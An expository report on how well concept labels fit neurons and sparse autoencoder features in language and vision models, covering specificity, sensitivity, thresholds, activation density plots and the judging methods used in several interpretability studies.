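# Specificity and Sensitivity of Concept Labels for Neurons and Sparse Autoencoder Features

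## What a concept label claims, and the two ways it can be wrong

Interpretability researchers often label a neuron or sparse autoencoder feature with a short phrase, such as "Arabic script" or "harmful requests", usually after reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. Specificity and sensitivity measure how well such a label fits. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the neuron or feature is active. Sensitivity is the probability that the neuron or feature is active when the concept is present. A label can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The strongest examples are a poor guide to both because they leave out weaker activations and all the inputs that cause no activation.

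### Neurons, features and firing

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a list of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron fires if its activation exceeds a cut-off, usually zero, and is otherwise silent.

Labelling would be easy if each neuron stood for one concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls such neurons monosemantic, but cautions that this depends heavily on what counts as a single concept. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in the paper's own small language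 model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text, a mixture that no short phrase covers.

The usual explanation for neurons that fire for many concepts is superposition. A network can use more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions, each spread over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in many directions. This works as long as most concepts are absent from most tokens, because overlapping directions then seldom interfere. Superposition may not be the only cause, though. Bricken and colleagues analysed a toy case with a single neuron, either on or off, and four mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires on one of the four inputs, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces the loss,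 so it favours the ambiguous neuron even without superposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. From a layer's activation vector x it computes a much longer vector f, and from f it rebuilds x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The function σ sets low values to zero. Training penalises feature activity and the distance between x and its reconstruction x̂, so the SAE learns to rebuild each token from a few features. The total number of features is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and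 colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, and aimed for 80 or 160 active features per token.

SAE features tend to be more monosemantic than neurons, but researchers label both in much the same way, and the labels can fail in the same ways. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any single number that a network computes from its input, which covers both neurons and SAE features.

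### The label as a claim about inputs

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a label such as "days of the week" as a falsifiable claim that the unit fires on all the inputs that match the label, and only on those. Formally, for every input q in a test set, the unit's activation on q is above zero if and only if q belongs to the set of strings that the label denotes. They acknowledge that a weakness of this definition is that the set can be ambiguous. For example, they decided that "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, but English usage varies, so an explanation may itself need explaining. The claim also covers only which inputs activate the unit. They tested separately, by intervening on the neurons, whether the unit affects the model's output in a matching way.

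A unit under such a claim works as a detector, and four things can happen on any token.

| | Unit fires | Unit is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | hit | miss |
| Concept absent | false alarm | correct silence |

Both errors can occur with the same label. GPT-4 labeled a neuron in GPT-2 XL "days of the week." Huang and colleagues found that the neuron fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

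The definitions of the two rates come from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bulletin of informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team. The July issue defines specificity as the "likelihood that a concept is present given that a detector fires", and sensitivity as the likelihood that the detector fires given that the concept is present. In terms of the four outcomes:

specificity = hits / (hits + false alarms)

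sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses)

A researcher can measure a label's specificity by collecting inputs that activate the unit and checking whether they contain the concept, or its sensitivity by collecting inputs that contain the concept and checking whether they activate the unit. Two papers criticise earlier work for opposite omissions because that work started from different sets of examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) objects that people characterise SAE features by their activating examples, which leave out the cases where a feature fails to activate on its concept. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), on neurons in convolutional networks, objects that earlier work showed that inputs matching a label activate the neuron but neglected how often other inputs activate it too.

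Specificity and sensitivity both depend on the wording of the label. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that fires on the three pets. With the label "pet", specificity and sensitivity are both 100%. With "animal", specificity is still 100% but sensitivity drops to 50%. With "dog", sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 67%. The unit is the same in all three cases, so anyone who reports only specificity can raise it by choosing a broader label.

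Gurnee and colleagues use the same patterns to diagnose how a neuron differs from its label. Many false alarms with few misses suggest that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something more general than the label. Few false alarms with many misses suggest that it represents something narrower, such as French nouns where the label is "French". SAE features are harder to diagnose because the error may lie in the feature rather than the label. A neuron is part of the model, so any mismatch counts against the label, but an SAE feature is a learned approximation to something in the model. As Tian and colleagues point out, a miss can mean that the description is loose or that the feature fails to fire where it should. The four counts alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

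### A worked example, and a clash of terms

Suppose 1,000 tokens in a sample of 1,000,000 carry the concept in a unit's label. The unit fires on 1,200 tokens, and 700 of those carry the concept. It therefore has 700 true positives, 500 false positives, 300 false negatives and 998,500 true negatives. Its specificity is 700 out of 1,200, or 58%, and its sensitivity is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%.

Someone trained in medical testing would object to the first of these figures. What Anthropic calls specificity is what statisticians call precision. (Its sensitivity is the same as recall.) In medicine, the specificity of a test is the probability that it comes back negative for a person who does not have the disease. The corresponding figure for a unit, its statistical specificity, is the probability that it stays silent given that the concept is absent:

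statistical specificity = correct silences / (correct silences + false alarms)

For the invented unit this is 998,500 out of 999,000, or 99.95%, even though more than two in five of its firings are wrong. The concept is absent from 999 of every 1,000 tokens, so a unit that rarely fires will score close to 100% on this measure whatever its label.

Interpretability researchers also use "specificity" in this other direction. EleutherAI, a research group, asked in a post whether written labels could replace an SAE's encoder. A language model read each label and predicted whether the feature was active on a given token, and the predictions were checked against the feature's real state. In that post, "sensitivity" is the share of active features that the predictions catch, and "specificity" is the share of inactive features that they correctly mark as inactive. The label is now the detector instead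 of the unit. The post's sensitivity is therefore close to Anthropic's specificity, since both measure how often the label fits when the unit fires. The post's specificity has no counterpart in Anthropic's pair. It also differs slightly from the unit's medical specificity, because it is a share of the cases where the unit is silent rather than those where the concept is absent. In the invented example, the post's specificity would be 998,500 out of 998,800, or 99.97%.

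The post also shows that predictions with high specificity can still include many false positives. Its predictions were right for 90% of inactive features, but the SAE had about 131,000 features, with around 50 active at a time, so the 10% error rate meant about 13,000 false positives. EleutherAI estimated that specificity would have to reach 99.9% or more.

Switching to "precision" and "recall" does not remove the confusion. Gurnee et al. treat the neuron as the classifier, while Huang et al. and Oikarinen et al. treat the label as the predictor of the unit, which swaps the meanings of the two terms.

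| Quantity | Anthropic | Gurnee and colleagues | Huang and colleagues; Oikarinen and colleagues | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present, given firing | specificity | precision | recall | sensitivity |
| Firing, given concept present | sensitivity | recall | precision | precision |
| Concept absent, given silence | no term | no term | no term | specificity |

Both conventions are coherent, but a reported "recall of 0.5" can mean either that half of a unit's firings are false alarms or that the unit misses half of the concept's occurrences, and readers need the formula to tell which. This report uses specificity and sensitivity in Anthropic's sense, which treats the unit as the detector, because that suits the question of how far a label holds.

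### Every figure depends on a threshold

Now suppose the researcher counts the invented unit as firing only when its activation is fairly strong. It then fires on 300 tokens, and 290 of them carry the concept.

| | Low threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 700 | 290 |
| False alarms | 500 | 10 |
| Misses | 300 | 710 |
| Correct silences | 998,500 | 998,990 |
| Specificity | 58% | 97% |
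| Sensitivity | 70% | 29% |
| Statistical specificity | 99.95% | 99.999% |

Depending on the threshold, the same unit with the same label can have mediocre specificity and catch most of the concept, or have excellent specificity and miss most of it. Both measures are therefore meaningful only at a stated threshold, and Anthropic's definition allows for this by referring to a feature having "activation of a certain level". As the threshold rises, sensitivity can only fall or stay the same, because every token that passes the higher cut-off also passes the lower one. Specificity usually rises, but only if strong activations carry the concept more often than weak ones do.

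For at least some units, the share of firings that match the label rises with activation. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that fires on Arabic script. Arabic text accounted for 25% of its firings where the feature was barely active and 98% at activations above 5. A histogram of activations makes this change visible.

Counting every activation of an SAE feature above zero leaves the choice of cut-off to the training procedure. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a toy direction on which readings are high when the concept is present and scatter around zero when it is absent. The simplest σ, ReLU, passes positive values and zeroes the rest. With its cut-off at zero, the unit fires on half of the inputs that lack the concept. Raising the cut-off removes those false alarms, but ReLU also measures strength from the cut-off,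 so every genuine activation comes out too low.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how strongly it is active. Its activation function, JumpReLU, gives each feature a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Training adjusts the threshold to balance reconstruction error against the number of active features. The label has no effect on the threshold because it is written after training.

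An SAE's sparsity setting has a similar effect. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a word. SAEs with few active features per token tended to learn units with high specificity and low sensitivity, and those with many tended towards the reverse. Two research groups that both count every activation above zero could therefore report different specificity and sensitivity for the same concept in the same model if they trained their SAEs to different levels of sparsity.

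### What each error costs

Low specificity misleads anyone who takes each firing as a sign that the concept is present. If the invented unit raised an alert each time it fired at the low threshold, 500 of its 1,200 alerts would be wrong. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, raises this problem with a feature that Anthropic extracted from its model Claude 3 Sonnet and named after the Golden Gate Bridge. It argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", since most of the time the feature is active the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Bricken and colleagues put specificity first for a related reason. Polysemantic units fire on unrelated material, so evidence that a feature fires only in one rare context counts directly against the ordinary kind of polysemanticity.

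When a label has low sensitivity, the concept can be present even though the unit does not fire. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature labelled "harmful requests". If it fires on all harmful requests, studying it can reveal how the model handles harmful input in general, but if it fires on only some, the study covers only those, and the label does not indicate this. Low sensitivity matters more when the unit is used as a monitor. Chanin and colleagues warn that SAE features may be unreliable classifiers for bias or deceptive behaviour, because a feature that appears to track a concept can fail to fire on seemingly arbitrary instances of it.

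The second error is also much harder to notice. At the low threshold, a researcher could find all 500 false alarms by reading the invented unit's 1,200 firings. The 300 misses are among the 998,800 tokens on which the unit does not fire, about one in every 3,300, so no list of activating examples will contain them.

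## How activation density plots are built and read

An activation density plot is a histogram of a unit's activations by strength, usually coloured to separate activations where the concept is present from those where it is absent. A companion plot gives the share of activations at each strength where the concept is present. Unlike a list of top examples, the histogram includes weaker activations, which is often where a polysemantic unit responds to unrelated material. Both plots usually omit inputs that don't activate the unit, so they provide evidence about specificity but cannot show cases where the concept is present and the unit fails to activate.

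### From a corpus to a coloured histogram

Researchers first run the network over a large corpus and record the unit's activation on every token, or on every image patch in a vision model. The corpus must be large because SAE features fire rarely. Bricken and colleagues define a feature's density as the fraction of tokens on which its activation is not zero, and their features typically had densities between one in a thousand and one in a million. They built their plots from 100 million tokens and took only ten from each passage, so no passage could contribute more than ten firings. Even with 100 million tokens, a feature with a density of one in a million has only about 100 firings to plot.

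The next step is to drop the zero activations, because for a feature that fires on one token in a thousand, the bar at zero would be 999 times as tall as all the other bars combined. Without that bar, the plot no longer shows how often the feature is inactive, so dashboards print the density, the fraction of tokens on which the feature fires, beside the plot.

A histogram shows the remaining activations, with activation on the horizontal axis and the number of firings on the vertical axis. Weak firings can outnumber strong ones by several orders of magnitude, so many plots use a logarithmic count axis to keep the strong end visible. An exponential distribution, in which each equal step in activation cuts the count by the same factor, appears on this axis as a straight descending line.

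There are two ways to colour the bars. If a program can recognise the concept, it can check every firing, and the colours show exact counts. Bricken and colleagues did this for concepts that depend on the characters in the text, such as Arabic script. Nobody can write such a program for most concepts, so a person or a language model judges a random sample of inputs from each slice of the activation range, and the researcher colours the whole bar in the sample's proportions. These proportions are uncertain when the sample is small. If ten random firings from a slice all show the concept, the true share in that slice could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

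The coloured segments of a bar are hard to read on a logarithmic axis. For example, 100 of the 1,000 firings in a bar might show the concept. If the concept's colour is at the bottom and the axis starts at 1, that colour fills two thirds of the bar's height, though it represents only a tenth of the firings. A conditional plot avoids this by leaving out the counts and plotting the share of firings that show the concept against activation.

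The two plots hold different halves of the specificity figure. Write p(a) for the density of firings at activation a, which is the histogram, and s(a) for the share of those firings that show the concept, which is the conditional plot. Specificity at a threshold t is then

specificity(t) = ∫ s(a) p(a) da / ∫ p(a) da

with both integrals running from t up to the maximum. A conditional plot that stays near 100% over most of its width is compatible with low specificity if most firings lie in the narrow part where it does not.

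### Equal intervals and quantiles

The slices can be activation intervals, which divide the range from zero to the maximum into equal widths, or activation quantiles, which divide the firings into groups of equal size. Bricken and colleagues used 11 intervals. The two methods can give very different pictures of the same unit.

Suppose a unit's activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the largest activation in the corpus is 10, which is about the maximum expected from 20,000 firings.

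| Slice | Equal interval | Share of firings in the interval | Quantile holding 10% of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0–1 | 63% | 0–0.11 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 23% | 0.11–0.22 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 8.6% | 0.22–0.36 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 3.1% | 0.36–0.51 |
| 5 | 4–5 | 1.2% | 0.51–0.69 |
| 6 | 5–6 | 0.43% | 0.69–0.92 |
| 7 | 6–7 | 0.16% | 0.92–1.2 |
| 8 | 7–8 | 0.06% | 1.2–1.6 |
| 9 | 8–9 | 0.02% | 1.6–2.3 |
| 10 (strongest) | 9–10 | 0.008% | 2.3–10 |

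About 12,600 of the 20,000 firings fall in the lowest interval, and one or two fall in the highest. The quantiles instead separate weak activations finely but strong ones poorly. Six of the ten lie below 0.92, and the strongest covers everything from 2.3 to 10.

The choice between equal intervals and quantiles affects the specificity calculated for a label. Suppose the concept is present in 20% of the firings below 1, 60% of those between 1 and 2, and 95% of those above 2. On a conditional plot with ten intervals of width 1, eight of the ten points are at 95%, and the unweighted average is 84%. The unit's actual specificity, with every firing counted once, is 39%. An average over quantiles gives 39% directly, because each quantile holds the same number of firings. Equal intervals are still better for drawing the sample, because they include rare strong firings that a random sample would almost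 always miss, but an average over them should weight each interval by its share of the firings.

Equal intervals also depend on the largest value, so a single outlier can distort the plot. If the same unit also fired once at 30, perhaps on a garbled string in the corpus, each interval would be 3 wide. The lowest would hold 95% of the firings, the second 4.7%, the third 0.24%, and the fourth one or two firings. The next five would be empty, and the tenth would hold the outlier. The plot would no longer show the gradual rise in the concept's share, because that rise would fall within the lowest interval. The share would be 37% there and then jump to 95%. The outlier would barely move the quantile boundaries. One remedy for equal intervals is to end them at a high percentile, such as the 99.9th, and put everything above it in a single slice.

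Suppose a dashboard shows only the 20 strongest of the unit's 20,000 firings. In this example, all 20 have activations above about 6.9, and 19 would be expected to show the concept. A reader would reasonably call the label accurate, although the concept is absent in three in five of the unit's firings.

### The curve detector study

The method came out of research on vision models. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) wrote *Curve Detectors* to show sceptics that at least some neurons track a feature a person can name. They studied neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, focusing on neuron 3b:379, which appears to respond to curves at a particular orientation.

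They looked first at the neuron's value before ReLU, because this also shows how close an inactive neuron is to firing. The average was about −200, and the neuron fired in 11% of cases. Above zero, the counts fell off exponentially. In images sampled from across the range, the strongest activations came from clear curves, weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle, and values near zero mostly from straight lines. The strongest negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. Many of the images with the highest activations were clocks, so looking only at those could have suggested that the neuron detects clocks.

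To quantify the pattern, the team drew a fixed number of images at random from each activation bin. Nick Cammarata sorted the more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the strong end. But he had labelled many images that made the neuron fire as neither curves nor imperfect curves. The team then visualised which earlier neurons had driven the response to those images, and found subtle curves in many of the images. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages after hundreds of similar pictures, and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real.

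Labelling errors probably explain some of the disagreement, but the visualisation is weaker evidence for this than a second labeller would have been. It shows whatever excited the neuron, and for this neuron that would tend to look like a piece of a curve even in an image that no person would describe as a curve.

The team then combined the labels with the distribution of activations over the whole ImageNet photograph collection, and the result was less favourable. Strong activations were too rare to see on the plot, and the neuron seemed to fire weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling error and the rarity of curves, so they gave no precision-recall curve. Their caution is reasonable. If a neuron is silent or nearly so on a million image patches and fires strongly on a thousand, a labeller who wrongly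 sees a curve in 1% of the first group creates 10,000 apparent misses, ten times the number of strong firings. On a plot weighted by activation, which they thought a fairer measure of what the neuron contributes, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%.

### Three neurons in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to more abstract concepts in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Some CLIP neurons respond to the same person or place in photographs, drawings and written words.

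Their procedure resembled the earlier one but covered a wider range of activations. They divided this range into equal intervals, from the most negative value to the most positive, and searched the validation images until each interval held a fixed number. Filling the extreme intervals meant checking millions of images. A labeller then chose categories and sorted the images without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. He knew what the team thought the neuron represented, so the blinding was only partial. The plots show the probability of each category at each activation, with activation measured in standard deviations from zero.

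The best-known result concerns a neuron for Donald Trump. Goh and colleagues estimated from about 650 labelled images that more than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to him. People close to him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced weaker activations. Images related to black and gay rights produced strongly negative values, which a histogram that begins at zero would have hidden. Only four of the labelled images fell into that category, so the team collected 20 more through an image search, and these reliably gave values roughly three to six standard deviations below zero.

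The neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana" represents part of Africa. In a sample of more than 400 labelled images, its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about the ethnicity of the people pictured. Goh and colleagues suggested that ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but is implicit in any picture of a person, whereas a flag is strong evidence but rare. They described this as the first neuron they had studied closely with a distinct change of regime between medium and strong activations. A label written from the top examples would have named the countries and missed the more common medium activations.

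They made a similar plot for a neuron they associated with mental illness, whose most negative activations came from exercise, sport and music events. Cammarata made the plots for all three neurons, labelling more than 1,500 images. The results for the curve detector and the CLIP neurons therefore rest largely on one person's judgement. The researchers also chose the neurons because they looked interesting. The studies show that the content a unit responds to can change across its activation range, but they don't estimate how often this happens.

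Chris Olah, an author of both vision studies, later developed the coloured activation plots that Bricken and colleagues used for language-model features.

### What feature dashboards show

Researchers now browse units on public dashboards such as Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin. It lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions from models ranging from GPT-2 to Google's Gemma 4. Each feature's page shows the passages that activate it most, its density, and the tokens it makes more or less likely to come next. Users can also enter their own text to see where the feature fires and look for misses.

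The page for one feature in GPT-2 small is typical. Two language models wrote its labels, "words related to the Arabic language" and "references to the Arabic language". The tokens it promotes most are led by "Arabic" and "Arab", and also include "Hebrew", "Persian" and "Hindi". Its density is 0.014%, measured on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, so it fired on about 440 of some 3.1 million tokens.

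Automatic labels rely heavily on a feature's highest activations. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* documentation, the platform has labelled many features by showing their top activations to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 and asking for an explanation. Another of its methods gives the model the 24 tokens around the maximum activation and the ten tokens that the feature most promotes. Labels written this way describe the strongest activations, and whether they also fit weaker ones has to be checked separately.

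"Activation density" on a dashboard is a single percentage, while an activation density plot shows a distribution of activation strengths. The percentage depends on the corpus, which differs from page to page. The GPT-2 page uses web text, and a page for a Gemma 3 feature uses about 122 million tokens of chat data. The Gemma 3 page gives the density as 0.000%. With rounding to three decimals, the feature could still have fired up to about 600 times.

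### Reading the shapes

A second hump, away from the pile of weak firings near zero, can have several causes. In the toy case behind gated SAEs, the weak readings around zero are false alarms and the high ones are hits for the same concept, so a threshold between the two humps would separate them almost perfectly. The strong hump could also come from a second concept that activates the unit more strongly, or from boilerplate that recurs throughout the corpus. Telling these cases apart requires the colours or samples from both humps. On a logarithmic axis, it also helps to check how many firings a bump contains, since one far to the right may have only two or three.

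The content that activates a neuron can change completely across activation levels even when the density plot slopes smoothly and has no second hump. Goh and colleagues note that neuron activations generally fall off exponentially towards the extremes, and they found the shift from ethnicity to flags by labelling images at each level.

Activation density plots usually show many weak activations and few strong ones, and this shape alone is not evidence against a label. The curve detector's plot has this shape, and because clear curves are rare in photographs, a good detector should seldom fire strongly. A lack of weak activations is not evidence for a label either. In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature's histogram starts at its learned threshold, so the gap on the left reflects how the researchers trained the SAE.

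How often a unit fires is more informative, because it limits how good any label can be. The number of hits cannot exceed the number of firings or the number of tokens that carry the concept. It follows that

specificity ≤ prevalence / density

sensitivity ≤ density / prevalence

where prevalence is the share of tokens that carry the concept. The invented unit that fires on 1,200 tokens in a million, for a concept present on 1,000, could not have had a specificity above 83% even if it had caught every instance. Another feature on Neuronpedia has a density of 1.257%. If someone gave it a label for a concept found on 0.1% of the tokens in that corpus, at most 8% of its firings could be right. High density does not make a unit polysemantic, since it may track something common, such as punctuation. It does rule out narrow labels.

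Rare firing is poor evidence that a unit detects a narrow concept. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the densities of all the features in each SAE, many of the plots had two peaks. In one case, the peaks were near one firing in 100,000 tokens and one in ten million. They report, anecdotally, that almost all the features in the denser group were interpretable and almost none in the rarer group, which they suspect is an artefact of training. Neel Nanda, whose replication appears alongside their paper, found that more than half of his features formed such a rare group, and that nearly all of these rare features detected almost the same direction. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. Very rare units are also hard to plot, because a unit that fires once in ten million tokens fires only about ten times in a corpus of 100 million, too few to show the shape of a histogram.

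## Judging whether the concept is present at each activation level

A conditional plot requires judging, for every sampled firing, whether the input contains the concept. Researchers have used computer programs, human readers, language models and collections of labelled photographs to do this. With all four methods, labels fit worse as activation weakens. The size of the decline depends partly on how broadly the label is worded and partly on the judge, whose errors can make a unit look better or worse than it is.

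### Computed proxies

Bricken and colleagues used programs to judge four SAE features, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) and Hebrew. For each concept they wrote a proxy, a formula that scores how much likelier a string s is under the concept than in the corpus as a whole:

score(s) = log [ P(s | concept) / P(s) ]

A positive score means the string is more typical of the concept than of ordinary text. The researchers chose this form because a feature in their one-layer model has a roughly linear effect on the next-token logits, so they expected training to make activations track log-likelihoods.

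P(s) is the product of the frequencies of the tokens in s. For base64, P(s | concept) treats the string as a random sequence of the 64 permitted characters. Each permitted character contributes a factor of 1/64, and any other character contributes 10⁻¹⁰, which effectively rules the string out. Suppose the token "Qg" makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the corpus. Its probability under base64 is 1/64², or about one in 4,100, so the ratio is 24 and the score is 3.2. If "the" makes up 3% of tokens, its score is −9.0.

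Scores add up along a string, and a feature may be responding to earlier tokens as well as the current one. The team therefore computed the score for strings of several lengths ending at the current token and kept the highest. Five tokens like "Qg" in a row score 16, so if the letters "the" came next, the whole string would still score 7.

Arabic letters do not occur at random, so the Arabic proxy uses Bayes' rule instead. P(s) cancels, which leaves

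score(s) = log [ P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ]

P(Arabic | s) is 1 if every character of s belongs to a Unicode block for Arabic script and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If Arabic makes up 0.13% of the data, these values give scores of 6.6 and −16.4. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens, and a single token holding half a character belongs to no block. For those fragments, the team sampled occurrences and used the fraction that came from Arabic text. A fragment that comes from Arabic text only 1% of the time would still score 2.0, because 1% is well above 0.13%. A cut-off at zero therefore excludes any string containing a whole non-Arabic character, but it can admit fragments that rarely come from Arabic text.

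The Arabic script feature (A/1/3450 in the paper) did well on this test. The share of its firings that are on Arabic text rises from 25% among the weakest to 98% among the strong ones and is 81% overall, although Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of training tokens.

Three in four of the weakest firings are not on Arabic text, so a faint activation does not prove that the text is Arabic. It is still strong evidence, because Arabic is about 190 times as common among those firings as in the corpus. Since 81% of all firings are on Arabic text, these weakest firings can make up at most about a quarter of the total, even if every other firing is on Arabic. This is unlike the invented unit in the previous section, whose weakest interval held 63% of the firings.

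### What the proxies get wrong

A program applies its rule consistently, but the rule may not match the concept. The mismatch was clearest for DNA. The rule modelled DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, and scored at least two tokens at a time because a single token such as "CAT" also occurs in ordinary text. All ten random examples at activations above 6 were DNA sequences. At lower activations, the rule often scored the text as something else.

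The researchers then read random examples from four activation levels, including zero, and checked the cases where the feature and the proxy disagreed. In all but two of these cases, the feature did indicate DNA. For example, the proxy had rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where "5'-" introduces a sequence, and switching the feature off there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. The apparent fall in specificity at weak activations was therefore largely measurement error, although the researchers who overruled the proxy knew which result they hoped for, which may have biased their judgments.

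The Hebrew feature fired weakly on text that wasn't Hebrew, especially languages in other non-Latin scripts. Some of its strong firings also counted as errors, but many of these seem to have been on spaces and punctuation within Hebrew text, which are outside the Hebrew Unicode block. The Arabic proxy also goes by Unicode block, so the 98% for Arabic may be slightly too low.

The base64 proxy is too broad because it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F and are just as unlike ordinary text. It therefore counts some wrong firings as hits. It also makes sensitivity look too low, because it counts a miss whenever the feature doesn't fire on a hexadecimal string. A proxy that is too narrow, like the one for DNA, makes specificity look too low.

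The team also computed the Pearson correlation between each feature's activation and its proxy. The correlation is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. To check whether the features were accidents of one training run, they trained a second model on the same data from a different random start and found its most similar feature to each original one.

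| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Both misses and false alarms lower the correlation, and the Arabic and Hebrew features miss some tokens that companion features cover, so the first column does not measure specificity. The gap between the columns is more useful. If the base64 feature were mostly noise, an independently trained feature would be unlikely to have a correlation of 0.85 with it. This supports the researchers' view that the proxy causes most of the disagreement. It does not show that "base64" is the right label, since both features could respond to a related property that the label does not describe.

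The second model's Arabic feature was also more specific than the first model's at activations between 0 and 1. The concept and the training data were the same, so a feature's specificity at low activations can differ between training runs even when its specificity at high activations hardly changes.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these features because they were easy to analyse. A proxy for text about fantasy games would be much harder to write.

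### A person scoring one interval at a time

For a broader sample, the team relied on human judgement, which they trusted more than any metric they had. They thought their earlier work had focused too much on the strongest examples, so they sampled from across the 11 activation intervals of each feature or neuron. In a blind evaluation, co-author Adam Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, about two and a half each.

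He first interpreted the unit using examples from all the intervals and the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next. He then gave points as follows.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Consistency of the activating tokens with it | 0–5 |
| Consistency of the promoted tokens with it | 0–3 |
| Clear separation between consistent and inconsistent promoted tokens | 0–1 |
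| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because a full score for promoted tokens leaves nothing to separate. The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The researchers considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8, a threshold they called very subjective.

Examples from strong activation intervals matched the interpretation more often than examples from weak ones. This result is more informative than it would be for a label written from the top examples, because Jermyn had already seen weak activations when he chose his interpretation and could have worded it to include them.

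The median of 12 is less informative about how often the concept is present when a feature fires, because only five of the 14 points concern whether the activating tokens fit. "Specificity" in the last item means how narrow the interpretation is, which differs from its meaning here. An interval in which none of the tokens fit could still score 9 if the feature earned full marks for confidence, promoted tokens and narrowness.

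The sampling gives each interval equal weight, so the median also describes a typical part of a feature's activation range, but a typical firing may well fit worse. Jermyn scored features and neurons the same way, so the large gap between them does not depend on either point.

### A language model with a rubric

Reading is slow, and by 2024 language models could do much of it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. Their features were often abstract, so there was no set of characters for a program to look for. Instead they asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to read text on which a feature fired and rate how well the feature's description matched it:

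| Score | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely irrelevant throughout, relative to ordinary internet text |
| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the activating text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating text, or related to the context near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activations for each of four features matched the feature's description, and plotted how often each score occurred at each activation level. The features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, monuments and popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. Claude rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions, and its ratings fell as activation weakened.

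Some of the weak activations were related to the label. The bridge feature fired weakly on other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The transit feature, whose strong activations included trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The judge gives such partial matches intermediate scores, while a yes-or-no proxy would have to count each one as a hit or an error.

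*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* uses the same plot to object to the bridge feature's name. The median activation was scored "irrelevant", and the label fits well only at very high activations. These make up less than 10% of the total, a figure estimated by eye from the graph. Anthropic's feature browser shows examples from equal intervals, and the notes propose that it also show what share of activations each group represents, such as 0.4%. Readers could then see that a page of good examples may describe very few activations.

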